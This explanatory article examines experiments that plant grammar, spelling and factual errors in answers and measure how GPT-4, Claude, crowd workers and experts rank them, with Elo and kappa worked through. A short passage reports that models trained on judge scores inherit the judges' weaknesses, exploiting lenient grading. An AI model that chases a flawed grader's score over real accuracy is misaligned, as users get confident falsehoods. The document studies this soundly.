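# Grammar errors versus factual errors: experiments that plant flaws in answers judged by language models

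## What does it mean to plant an error and ask a judge about it?

Planted-error experiments measure what raises or lowers the grade a language model gives a piece of writing. A researcher takes a sound answer to a question, deliberately adds a flaw, and checks how far the grade falls. The grader, called an LLM judge, is a large language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Because the researcher put the flaw there, nobody needs to argue about whether it exists.

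Wu and Aji (2025) found in *Style Over Substance*, which first circulated in 2023, that GPT-4 ranked answers with several major factual errors above answers with faulty grammar. One would expect a judge to penalize false statements more, because they can leave the reader with bad advice, whereas spelling and grammar mistakes leave an answer's claims intact.

### Uses of LLM judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of using language models as judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to rank chat assistants on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on such questions, and human graders are slow and expensive. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans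 agreed with each other. That figure leaves out ties and inconsistent votes; Wu and Aji point out that agreement drops to about 60% when they are included. Both figures are averages over answers that were not chosen for their flaws, so they can't show which flaws swayed the judge.

LLM judges have since become part of public leaderboards. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, describes how it uses them in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For AA-Briefcase, a test built on multi-week office projects, it draws its judges from panels of three models. Each side-by-side comparison is decided by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which compares the quality of the analysis separately from its presentation. If these judges misgrade, the ranking misleads people who use it to choose a model. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*,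 Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave this risk as a reason to test judges before relying on them.

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, they have a model write answers, score each one, and adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. A program can check a sum or a piece of code but not an essay, so a reward model or an LLM judge provides the score for essays, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge model as the "primary reward provider" at one stage of training. In a smaller case in *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and its score was used directly as the reward. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of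 81 at the best of ten checkpoints. A check with a different judge also showed an improvement but was inconclusive.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can pick up the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that when judges scored answers without reasoning first, training kept raising their scores while the verdict of a stronger judge got worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs on short factual questions and found that what carries over to new questions depends on the kind of verdict. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model memorised it for that one question. On the training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the model trained on their verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did; on new questions, the difference was 3 points. A judge's preference for a form of answer did carry over,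 as did its doubts about a whole category of question. When the judge rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this.

Yue and Vance varied length but did not test grammar or tone. If grammar and tone behave as length does, a model trained by a judge that is strict about language and lax about facts would learn to polish all its answers, but most of the false claims the judge accepted would appear only in answers to the questions where they arose. Lenient judging can still affect new questions in other ways. One model trained with a lenient judge never learned to say "I don't know" and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the same model was trained with an answer key.

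### The experiment, step by step

The experimenter picks a question, often one that an ordinary reader could answer, such as how to deal with stress, and gets a sound answer, usually written by a strong language model. The experimenter then makes flawed versions of that answer, each with a known kind of flaw, and submits them to the judge without revealing what is wrong with them. The penalty for a flaw is how much worse the flawed version does than the sound one. The experimenter then compares the penalties for different kinds of flaws.

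Here is one sentence in five versions.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Sound | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure is lower there. |
| Misspelt | Water boyls at 100 °C at sea levle and at a lower temprature on a mountain, because the air presure is lower there. |
| Ungrammatical | Water boil in 100 °C at sea level and at more low temperature on mountain, because air pressure are lower there. |
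| Sarcastic | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and, do sit down for this, at a lower temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure, of all things, is lower there. |
| False | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at a higher temperature on a mountain, because the air pressure is lower there. |

The misspelt and ungrammatical versions contain language errors. The sarcastic version is a tone change, a rewrite that alters the manner but is meant to keep the facts. The false version is a minimal edit that differs from the correct one by a single word and reads just as smoothly. It would count as a major factual error in Wu and Aji's usage because it gets the central fact wrong. Giving 90 °C instead of 100 °C would have been a minor error, a label they apply mostly to wrong numbers and invented names.

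In Wu and Aji's own examples about stress, the answer with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. The one with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji told GPT-4 to write about 100 words with one minor factual error, or with several, or to write like an intermediate learner of English who makes at least five major mistakes of grammar and fluency. GPT-4 also had to list its errors separately. It sometimes returned an answer with no errors, so the two researchers read every answer and edited where necessary.

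Doddapaneni and colleagues started from a finished answer and had GPT-4 Turbo alter it, with separate instructions for each type of flaw. The language errors included "This are good" and "Tocixity". The factual errors included changing 1987 to 1887, replacing Poland with London, and using a negation to reverse a claim. They also deleted facts that an answer needed, which left it incomplete without making any sentence false. They classed changes in tone or terminology under "consistency".

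Two further choices affect how much a judge penalizes a planted error. The first is how many errors an answer contains and how serious they are. Comparing five grammar mistakes with one wrong date is a different test from comparing one with one. The second is how much else changes along with the flaw. In Wu and Aji's examples, the sound answer about stress covers sleep, meditation and the support of friends, while the misspelt answer opens with deep breaths and closes with hobbies, so a judge could prefer either for its advice. To check for judges that react to any change at all, Doddapaneni and colleagues included 516 harmless changes that a good judge should not penalize, many of them paraphrases that kept every fact.

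### Noticing an error and weighing it

The average penalty for a planted error depends on how often the judge detects the error and how many points it deducts when it does. Suppose a judge detects every ungrammatical answer and deducts one point each time, but detects a false statement in only one answer out of four and then deducts four points. If an undetected error loses no points, the average penalty is the detection rate times the deduction, which is one point in both cases (1 × 1 and ¼ × 4). The averages alone don't show that this judge treats falsehood as four times as serious. The remedy for a low penalty also depends on its cause. A judge that misses false statements needs knowledge, such as a correct answer to compare with, whereas one that detects them but deducts too little needs different instructions about what matters.

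One of Wu and Aji's examples shows both failures in a single verdict. GPT-4 had to choose between two answers about resolving conflict at work. The longer one recommended the "Ollivander Method", a trust-building ritual that leads to a magical solution, and a "Watson 5-step resolution technique". The shorter one was correct but had several language errors. In its explanation, GPT-4 connected the name Ollivander with Harry Potter but gave the error little weight, writing that the reference "mildly affects the accuracy". It listed the five-step technique, apparently also invented, among the practical methods. It then chose the longer answer, citing its greater detail, and never mentioned the other answer's language. Its instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and didn't mention spelling or grammar.

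Doddapaneni and colleagues looked for the same split on a larger scale. They collected cases in which a judge had given the altered answer the same score as the original, and had a second model search the judge's explanations for mentions of a mistake. Some explanations mentioned an error that had not changed the score, but many others did not mention the error at all. A written explanation is imperfect evidence of whether the judge noticed an error, since a model can give reasons that played no part in its verdict, but it is better evidence than the score alone.

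### Pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and grades it. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of competing answers, so twelve answers make 66 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. They add that single-answer scoring requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences between answers, and that its grades may shift when the judge model changes.

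The order of the answers matters in a pairwise test. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude v1 in only 24%. Both models date from 2023, and the answers were so similar that people might have struggled too. The usual precaution is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

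When a judge gives a single grade, the scale can hide a flaw. Some of Doddapaneni and colleagues' prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which makes it hard for a judge to register one misspelling in an otherwise excellent answer. Widening the range to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

The formats also differ in how they compare grammar errors with factual errors. In single-answer scoring, the researcher compares how far each flaw lowers the grade from the sound answer's. In pairwise comparison, the researcher can make the judge choose between a true answer with grammar errors and a fluent false one. In either format, the researcher may also give the judge a reference answer known to be correct. The judge can then catch a factual error by spotting a discrepancy with the reference, without having to know the fact.

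### Elo ratings

To turn a mass of pairwise verdicts into a ranking, researchers often borrow the Elo system from chess. Each kind of answer takes the part of a player and carries a rating, R. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The share of points that player A should take from player B is A's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With A at 1200 and B at 900, the exponent is −300/400, or −0.75. Ten to that power is about 0.18, and 1 divided by 1.18 is about 0.85, so A should collect about 85% of the points. Some of that share may come from ties. Two players with equal ratings should each collect half the points.

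After each comparison, A's rating becomes R_A + K(S − E), where S is A's actual score, E is its expected score and K sets the size of the step. Wu and Aji used K = 32, so the player at 1200 gains about 5 points for beating the player at 900 and drops about 27 for losing. Because the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

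The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so whoever runs the ranking sets the level by convention. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 on AA-Briefcase, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600 on another of its leaderboards, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. To interpret a rating of 1200, a reader therefore needs to know which other answers were in the pool and how they fared.

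A wide gap in the ratings also doesn't have to mean a serious flaw, because each verdict records only which answer won, not by how much. Suppose two answers are identical except for one misspelling. Even a judge that gives misspellings little weight may pick the clean answer every time, because the answers differ in no other way. If it does, the gap will be as wide as if the other answer had contained dangerous advice.

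## How did GPT-4 and Claude rank the flawed answers in the first experiment?

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude compare 12 kinds of answer to the same 40 questions. Among the full-length answers, both judges ranked those with faulty grammar last, below answers with several major factual errors. Both ranked misspelt answers above the ones with major factual errors. Wu and Aji first circulated these results in July 2023 and presented them at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. Both judges are 2023 versions, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer ones.

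### Questions and answers

The questions come from *Vicuna*, a chatbot announcement by the university research group LMSYS. LMSYS had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of eight categories and then grade five chatbots' answers to them.

Wu and Aji kept 40 of the 80 questions, those labelled generic, knowledge, common sense and counterfactual. They dropped coding, maths and Fermi problems (rough numerical estimates from little information) because ordinary people would struggle to check the answers. They also dropped role-play and creative writing, where grades depend heavily on taste. Many of the remaining questions, like the one about stress, have no single correct answer, so a "factual error" can be bad advice as well as a wrong date.

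GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. Each set of six had one sound answer, three with factual errors and two with language errors.

GPT-4 received almost the same instructions for all three kinds of factual error. It was told to include "one minor", "several minor" or "several major" factual errors, and in each case these could be made-up names, wrong numbers, incorrect facts or incorrect suggestions. The difference between minor and major therefore depended on how GPT-4 interpreted the two words and on Wu and Aji's manual corrections. They estimated that the "several minor" and "several major" answers each contained about three errors.

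For the language errors, GPT-4 imitated either the intermediate learner of English described earlier or an "advanced learner", who makes only two or three minor errors of grammar and spelling. Wu and Aji label the intermediate learner's errors "grammatical" and the advanced learner's "spelling". The second label is loose, because their printed example of an advanced learner's answer has the grammar errors "exercise also reduce" and "A balance diet" as well as the misspellings "Whenevr", "overral" and "healty". The example contains at least seven mistakes, more than twice as many as GPT-4 was told to make.

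The intermediate learner's answer about stress is harder to read ("get with plenty sleep"), but it gives sound advice to exercise, meditate, sleep, eat healthily and avoid caffeine.

### The judges and their instructions

Each judge compared all 66 pairs of kinds in both orders for each of the 40 questions, which gives 66 × 2 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons per judge. Each kind took part in 880 of them, but it consisted of only 40 answers, each used 22 times. A few unusually bad answers could therefore shift the rating of their kind, and Wu and Aji give no margins of error.

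The judges were gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude-1.3. Wu and Aji took the judging prompt from *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning language models with less memory that also used GPT-4 to compare chatbots. The prompt's four criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail) are the ones LMSYS had used. The judge had to explain its evaluation first, then end with 1 or 2 for the better answer or 3 for a tie. It was also told to avoid bias and ignore the order of the answers.

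The last of these criteria favours longer answers. A judge could count spelling and grammar under helpfulness, since bad grammar can make advice hard to follow, but the prompt included no instruction to penalize misspellings that leave the meaning clear.

Wu and Aji added Claude because GPT-4 had written all the answers and might favour its own work. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve judge models, shows that this worry is reasonable. GPT-5 favoured answers written by gpt-4-0613 by 11 points, the largest such preference in the study. A general preference for its own work would not affect GPT-4's ranking here, since it wrote both the sound and the flawed answers. But the preference could affect the ranking if GPT-4 recognized its own style less easily in broken English. Claude's ranking is a useful check because Claude wrote none of the answers.

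### Ratings of the full-length answers

These are the Elo ratings of the 100-word answers, with the number of points each flawed kind scored below the sound kind.

| Kind of answer (about 100 words) | GPT-4 | Below sound | Claude | Below sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1482 | – | 1320 | – |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 67 | 1265 | 55 |
| Misspelt ("advanced learner") | 1213 | 269 | 1126 | 194 |
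| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 276 | 1182 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 621 | 979 | 341 |
| Ungrammatical ("intermediate learner") | 771 | 711 | 904 | 416 |

The ratings of all 12 kinds of answer average 1000 for both judges. Wu and Aji followed the procedure in *QLoRA*, where every competitor starts at 1000. Elo adds to the winner's rating exactly what it subtracts from the loser's, so the average stays at 1000. A rating of 1482 is therefore well above the average of this pool, half of which consists of 50-word answers.

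GPT-4's ratings fell as factual errors became more numerous and more serious, from 1482 through 1415 and 1206 to 861, and Claude's fell in the same order. The ranking of language errors looks wrong, because both judges lowered an answer's rating more for five or more grammar mistakes than for about three major factual errors.

The effect was milder for spelling. GPT-4 rated a misspelt answer about the same (1213 against 1206) as one with several minor factual errors, which were invented names or wrong numbers. Claude rated the misspelt answer 56 points lower than the one with several minor factual errors. Both judges rated the misspelt answer much lower than one with a single minor factual error, but the misspelt answer had two or three language errors, or more if the printed example is typical.

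Whether a language flaw lowers an answer's ranking more than a false statement does depends on which flaws one compares. Both models ranked answers with faulty grammar below answers with every kind of factual error in the experiment. They ranked misspelled answers below those with one minor factual error, and Claude also ranked them below those with several minor errors, but both models ranked them far above answers with several major errors.

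### What the ratings predict

A rating gap is easier to judge as an expected score. For major factual errors against faulty grammar, GPT-4's ratings differ by 861 − 771 = 90 points. The formula gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−90/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.60) ≈ 0.63

The answer with major factual errors should take about 63% of the points. Claude's 75-point gap gives 61%. The same calculation gives the following shares for other pairs.

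| First answer against second (both about 100 words) | First answer's share, GPT-4 | First answer's share, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Sound against one minor factual error | 60% | 58% |
| Sound against misspelt | 82% | 75% |
| Sound against several major factual errors | 97% | 88% |
| Sound against ungrammatical | 98% | 92% |
| One minor factual error against misspelt | 76% | 69% |
| Several minor factual errors against misspelt | 49% | 58% |
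| Several minor factual errors against ungrammatical | 92% | 83% |
| Misspelt against several major factual errors | 88% | 70% |
| **Several major factual errors against ungrammatical** | **63%** | **61%** |

A share of 63% is a modest preference for the answers with major factual errors. Over the 80 comparisons between those answers and the ungrammatical ones, it would mean about 50 points to 30. A judge that put truth first would give nearly all 80 points to the ungrammatical answers, because their claims are correct, so even an equal split would have been a poor result.

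The two judges differ more over spelling. The misspelt answer would be expected to win 88% of the points against the one with major factual errors under GPT-4's ratings, and 70% under Claude's. Most gaps between answers are narrower in Claude's ratings, which range from 662 to 1320 across the whole pool, than in GPT-4's, which range from 582 to 1482. Claude may have been less sensitive to the flaws, or its verdicts may have been less consistent. Elo ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because either would produce more wins for the worse answer.

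The percentages in the table are predictions based on Elo ratings, because Wu and Aji publish the ratings but not the results of each pairing. Each kind of answer has a single rating, which is used to predict its results against every opponent. But a judge might weigh grammar heavily when the other answer is fluent and hardly at all when it is also misspelt, and the actual percentages would then differ.

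Both judges also rated 50-word answers with major factual errors above those with faulty grammar. The ratings were 710 against 582 from GPT-4 and 782 against 662 from Claude, which give the answers with factual errors an expected 68% and 67% or so of the points in head-to-head comparisons. GPT-4 wrote the 50-word answers to the same questions but from separate instructions, so the answers and their errors were new, and the result would be hard to attribute to one unlucky batch.

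### The effect of length

Halving an answer's length often lowered its rating more than planting an error in it did. These are the ratings of the 50-word answers and the points each kind of answer lost compared with its 100-word version.

| Kind of answer (about 50 words) | GPT-4 | Lost by halving | Claude | Lost by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1096 | 386 | 1052 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 988 | 427 | 997 | 268 |
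| Several minor factual errors | 851 | 355 | 891 | 291 |
| Misspelt | 824 | 389 | 841 | 285 |
| Several major factual errors | 710 | 151 | 782 | 197 |
| Ungrammatical | 582 | 189 | 662 | 242 |

GPT-4 rated a correct answer 386 points lower when it was shortened to 50 words, a bigger drop than for misspelling (269) or several minor factual errors (276) in a full-length answer. As a result, it rated long answers with several minor factual errors (1206) above short, entirely correct ones (1096). Based on these ratings, the flawed answers should score about 65% against the short ones, and about 68% based on Claude's ratings.

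Wu and Aji report that answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The comparison with short answers holds only when the factual errors are minor. Both judges rated the short correct answer above the long one with several major factual errors, GPT-4 by 235 points and Claude by 73. GPT-4 sometimes chose the long answer even when its explanation showed that it had found the errors. The ratings suggest that it chose the long answer in a minority of cases, since a 235-point gap predicts a score of about 21% for that answer against the short one.

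Length can also reverse the result for spelling. A misspelt answer beats one with major factual errors when both are long or both are short. But GPT-4 rated the short misspelt answer at 824 and the long one with major factual errors at 861, which would give the long answer about 55% of the points. Claude's ratings would give it 69%. Extra length can also make up for faulty grammar. A long ungrammatical answer should beat an answer with major factual errors that is 50 words shorter, getting 59% of the points from GPT-4 and 67% from Claude.

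In the verdict about conflict at work, GPT-4 chose the answer with the "Ollivander Method", which was long and had several minor factual errors, over a short, misspelt one. This verdict was typical, since GPT-4's ratings imply that the first kind of answer should take 90% of the points against the second. The winner's length probably explains much of the result, because the two kinds are rated almost equally when they are the same length.

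Halving an answer's length lowered its ranking much less when the answer contained major factual errors or faulty grammar. This was true of both judges, but more so of GPT-4. One possible reason is that extra detail adds little when much of it is false or hard to read.

Part of this preference for longer answers is reasonable, because the prompt asked the judges to consider the level of detail, and a 100-word answer can give advice that a 50-word answer has no room for. Across all comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 67.9% of the time and Claude 66.8%. Those figures seem to include pairs in which both answers had the same target length and differed by only a few words. For the 36 pairings of a 100-word kind of answer with a 50-word kind, GPT-4's ratings predict that the longer answer would win about 76% of the time on average.

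Evidence on newer judges is mixed. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people who compared the same answers chose it in 60.2%. However, three of the judges are small models that the study treats as unreliable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (about 0.003 for both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6). Neither study halved an answer while keeping its quality otherwise the same, so the size of the length penalty for a current judge remains unknown.

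### The order of the answers

Both judges favoured whichever answer came first, despite the instruction to ignore the order.

| Verdict | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Second answer better | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| Tie | 5.2% | 2.8% |

Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would have chosen the first and second answers equally often. GPT-4 chose the first answer about 317 more times than the second. A pair adds two to this difference if GPT-4 chose the first answer in both orders, so its verdict must have depended on the order in at least 158 of the 2,640 pairs, or 6%. For Claude, the minimum is 8%. The true percentages could be much higher, because pairs in which a judge chose the second answer both times cancel out pairs in which it chose the first both times.

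Each answer appeared first as often as it appeared second, so this preference helped all kinds of answers equally and cannot explain why those with faulty grammar came last. It probably narrowed the gaps between ratings, because when a verdict depends on position, each answer wins in the favored position whatever its quality.

*QLoRA* had already reported that GPT-4 gave higher scores to the answer that came earlier in the prompt. Later work finds that the size of this effect varies widely between judges. With ties excluded, GPT-4 chose the first answer in 53.2% of Wu and Aji's comparisons and Claude in 54.1%, or 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points from an even split. In *Reliability without Validity*, the distance from an even split was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 for GPT-4o and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Its researchers had predicted that three models that reason before answering,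 GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. These figures do not show that GPT-4o was more biased than the older GPT-4, because they come from different sets of answers and position matters more when two answers are close in quality.

The position that judges favour can also differ between studies. The three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) leaned towards the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. That study had removed questions with an objectively correct answer, which may have given the judges less basis for choosing. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges leaned towards the first answer. They picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. They kept their verdict when the order was swapped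 in only 64.8%, so many verdicts can change with the order even when the overall lean is fairly modest.

### How far the two judges agree

Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comparisons in which the judges gave the same verdict, and p_e is the share expected if each judge had chosen verdicts at random in its usual proportions. The score is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 and Claude scored 0.51, which Wu and Aji call moderate.

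Two judges who chose the first answer, the second answer and a tie at the rates given above would agree by chance about 46% of the time. A kappa of 0.51 therefore means that GPT-4 and Claude agreed in about 74% of the comparisons (0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54 ≈ 0.74). Even so, their overall rankings of the six kinds of full-length answer differ only in the order of the misspelt answers and those with several minor factual errors, because averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of the disagreement about single pairs.

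Claude also ranked answers with faulty grammar below answers with major factual errors, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two models were independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested this with recent judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Among leading models from different companies, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models. Six such judges gave as much evidence as 1.9 judges with unrelated errors. Adding five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raised the figure to 3.8, because the two groups shared fewer errors with each other. Nobody has measured how many errors gpt-4-0613 and Claude-1.3 shared. If their errors were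 as similar as those of today's leading models, Claude's ranking adds some support to GPT-4's, but much less than a second independent test would.

The most similar newer experiment is *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of a correct and a flawed answer. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers and was told to make the errors hard to spot. A separate GPT-4o call rated their subtlety from 1 to 5, and answers that scored below 4 were rewritten up to three times. Judges did worse on the subtler errors, though the correlation was weak, at about −0.12. Each pair has a plain version, a polished one with a more formal and authoritative tone, and a padded one about twice as long. These versions can test whether polish or length affects how well judges identify the correct answer, but none has faulty grammar or spelling.

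## Did crowd workers and experts rank the same answers differently?

Wu and Aji also showed the answers to experts and crowd workers, who ranked them differently from each other and from GPT-4. The twenty experts put answers with several major factual errors far below answers with faulty grammar, the reverse of GPT-4's order. The several hundred crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated the two kinds almost the same. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are much less precise than the others.

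### Who the judges were

Wu and Aji recruited the crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting only people in the United States who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. The 377 workers made an average of 14 comparisons each, and none made more than 20. At that average, they made about 5,280 comparisons in total, which is the full set, so it seems that a single worker judged each comparison.

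Wu and Aji blocked verdicts for the first 20 seconds to make people read the answers. But two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so a worker could still vote without finishing them.

Wu and Aji chose the experts for their command of English, and all of them held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Each expert judged ten comparisons in about 20 minutes. Both groups had the same written instructions, but the experts also attended two tutorials on the criteria. Wu and Aji do not say what the tutorials taught. If the tutorials stressed checking facts, some of the difference between the groups comes from the training.

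### The two sets of ratings

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Experts, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1091 | 1162 | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1002 | 964 |
| Misspelt | 1041 | 1138 | 941 | 986 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 952 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 937 | 832 |
| Ungrammatical | 1015 | 1108 | 921 | 855 |

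The crowd's ratings run from 921 to 1091, a range of 170 points, compared with 330 for the experts (832 to 1162) and 900 for GPT-4. The crowd figures come from Wu and Aji's table, but their text gives 926 to 1086.

Elo's formula turns these ratings into expected shares of the points. GPT-4's shares are included for comparison.

| First answer against second (both about 100 words) | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
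|---|---|---|---|
| Sound against ungrammatical | 61% | 58% | 98% |
| Sound against several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Ungrammatical against one minor factual error | 42% | 46% | 2% |
| Ungrammatical against several minor factual errors | 48% | 62% | 8% |
| **Ungrammatical against several major factual errors** | **49%** | **78%** | **37%** |
| Misspelt against several major factual errors | 52% | 80% | 88% |

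Against the answer with major factual errors, the ungrammatical answer would take 49% of the points based on the crowd workers' ratings and 78% based on the experts' ratings.

Crowd workers and experts differed much more over facts than over language. Faulty grammar lowered an answer's rating by 76 points with the crowd and 54 with the experts, while several major factual errors lowered it by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. The workers seem to have reacted to broken English but either missed the false statements or didn't mind them. Random clicking alone is unlikely to explain their flat ratings, because it would have shrunk both penalties, and their penalty for grammar was no smaller than the experts'. Wu and Aji conclude that the crowd did not check facts. The crowd's ratings were just as flat when Wu and Aji asked workers to grade accuracy alone.

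GPT-4's ranking also differed from the experts'. It lowered an answer's rating by 621 points for major factual errors, more than twice the experts' penalty, and by 711 points for faulty grammar, about 13 times the experts' penalty. Because a consistent judge produces wider gaps than an inconsistent one, the ratio of the factual penalty to the grammar penalty is a fairer comparison. That ratio was 5 for the experts and 0.87 for both GPT-4 and the crowd, although the crowd's penalties are too small for its match with GPT-4 to mean much.

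### The claim in the abstract

Wu and Aji's abstract makes the general claim that factual errors lower an answer's rating less than brevity or faulty grammar. The experts' ratings support this only for answers with a single minor factual error, which were rated 29 points above the ungrammatical answers. Answers with several minor factual errors were rated 84 points below the ungrammatical ones, and answers with several major factual errors 216 points below.

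The experts' ratings also don't support the claim that short answers are rated below answers with factual errors. Experts rated a correct 50-word answer about the same as a 100-word answer with several minor factual errors (1029 against 1024) and 137 points above one with several major errors.

The crowd workers' ratings fit the abstract. They ranked answers with any of the three kinds of factual error above answers with faulty grammar and above the short, correct answer. By these ratings, a long answer with several major factual errors would take 58% of the points against the short, correct one. But answers with major errors were only 10 rating points above those with faulty grammar, and answers with several minor errors only 17.

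Experts also showed a much weaker preference for ungrammatical answers over those with major factual errors, the reverse of GPT-4's order, when the answers were 50 words long. They rated the ungrammatical ones at 855 and those with major factual errors at 832, which gives the ungrammatical answer an expected win rate of only 53%. Experts rated these ungrammatical answers 253 points lower than ones twice as long, the largest drop for any type of answer. Perhaps a short answer in broken English leaves too little usable advice, but with so few comparisons the drop may also be due to chance.

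### How precise the expert ratings are

Each of the 200 comparisons involves two answers, so each of the 12 kinds of answer appeared about 33 times on average (400 / 12). Wu and Aji say each kind appeared at least 28 times, and defend the sample by saying that chess officials consider 25 games enough to assess a player. According to the US Chess Federation's *Ratings & Tournament Directors*, members get a provisional rating after four games and an established one after 25. That rule determines when a rating becomes official, but it doesn't mean that 25 games are enough to tell apart two players of similar strength.

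A rough calculation gives the margin of error. If an answer wins about half its comparisons, the standard error of its share of the points after 33 of them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 33) ≈ 0.087

or 8.7 percentage points. Between evenly matched answers, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 60. It rises to about 65 for an answer that takes 70% of the points, because the curve is flatter there. The difference between two such ratings has a standard error of about √2 × 65 ≈ 92.

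The experts' 216-point gap between ungrammatical answers and those with major factual errors is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. The 95% range is roughly 36 to 396 points, which corresponds to an expected share of 55% to 91% for the ungrammatical answer. The experts probably preferred it, but how strongly is uncertain. GPT-4's 90-point gap in the other direction is more than three standard errors from the experts' figure, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Smaller gaps in the experts' column, such as the single point between misspelt answers and those with one minor factual error, are too small to indicate an order.

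These margins are approximate. Ties reduce them slightly, while an unusual expert or a few odd questions could make them larger.

The 78% is also mostly an extrapolation. The 200 comparisons are spread over 66 pairings, or about three for each, so the ratings for the two kinds of answer come almost entirely from comparisons with other opponents. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Elo Uncovered* that Elo rankings can be unreliable unless people have compared every pair of competitors thoroughly. They also found that averaging over at least 100 random orders largely stabilizes the ratings. Wu and Aji averaged over 10,000 orders, but reshuffling the same 200 verdicts adds no new evidence.

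The small sample may also have made the experts look less decisive than they were. Every kind of answer starts with a rating of 1000, which changes by at most 32 per comparison. One that takes 75% of the possible points against average opponents should settle near 1191, but after 33 comparisons it would have reached only about 1140. Wu and Aji attribute the narrow range of human ratings to indecision, but for the experts, part of it probably comes from ending the comparisons early. The true gap between faulty grammar and major factual errors may therefore be wider than 216 rating points.

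The crowd's ratings don't have this problem, since each kind of answer took part in 880 comparisons. By the same calculation, the standard error is about 12 points for each rating and about 17 for the difference between two ratings. The 10-point gap between major factual errors and faulty grammar is smaller than that, so we can't tell from the crowd's data which kind it preferred. Even 1,000 comparisons may not be enough to rank two such close competitors correctly. When Boubdir and colleagues simulated a competitor that beat another 51% of the time, some settings still ranked the two in the wrong order. The crowd's penalties of 66 points for major factual errors and 76 points for faulty grammar are large enough to be real.

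### Ties, order and length

| Verdict | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 45.9% | 35.5% |
| Second answer better | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| Tie | 9.3% | 20% |

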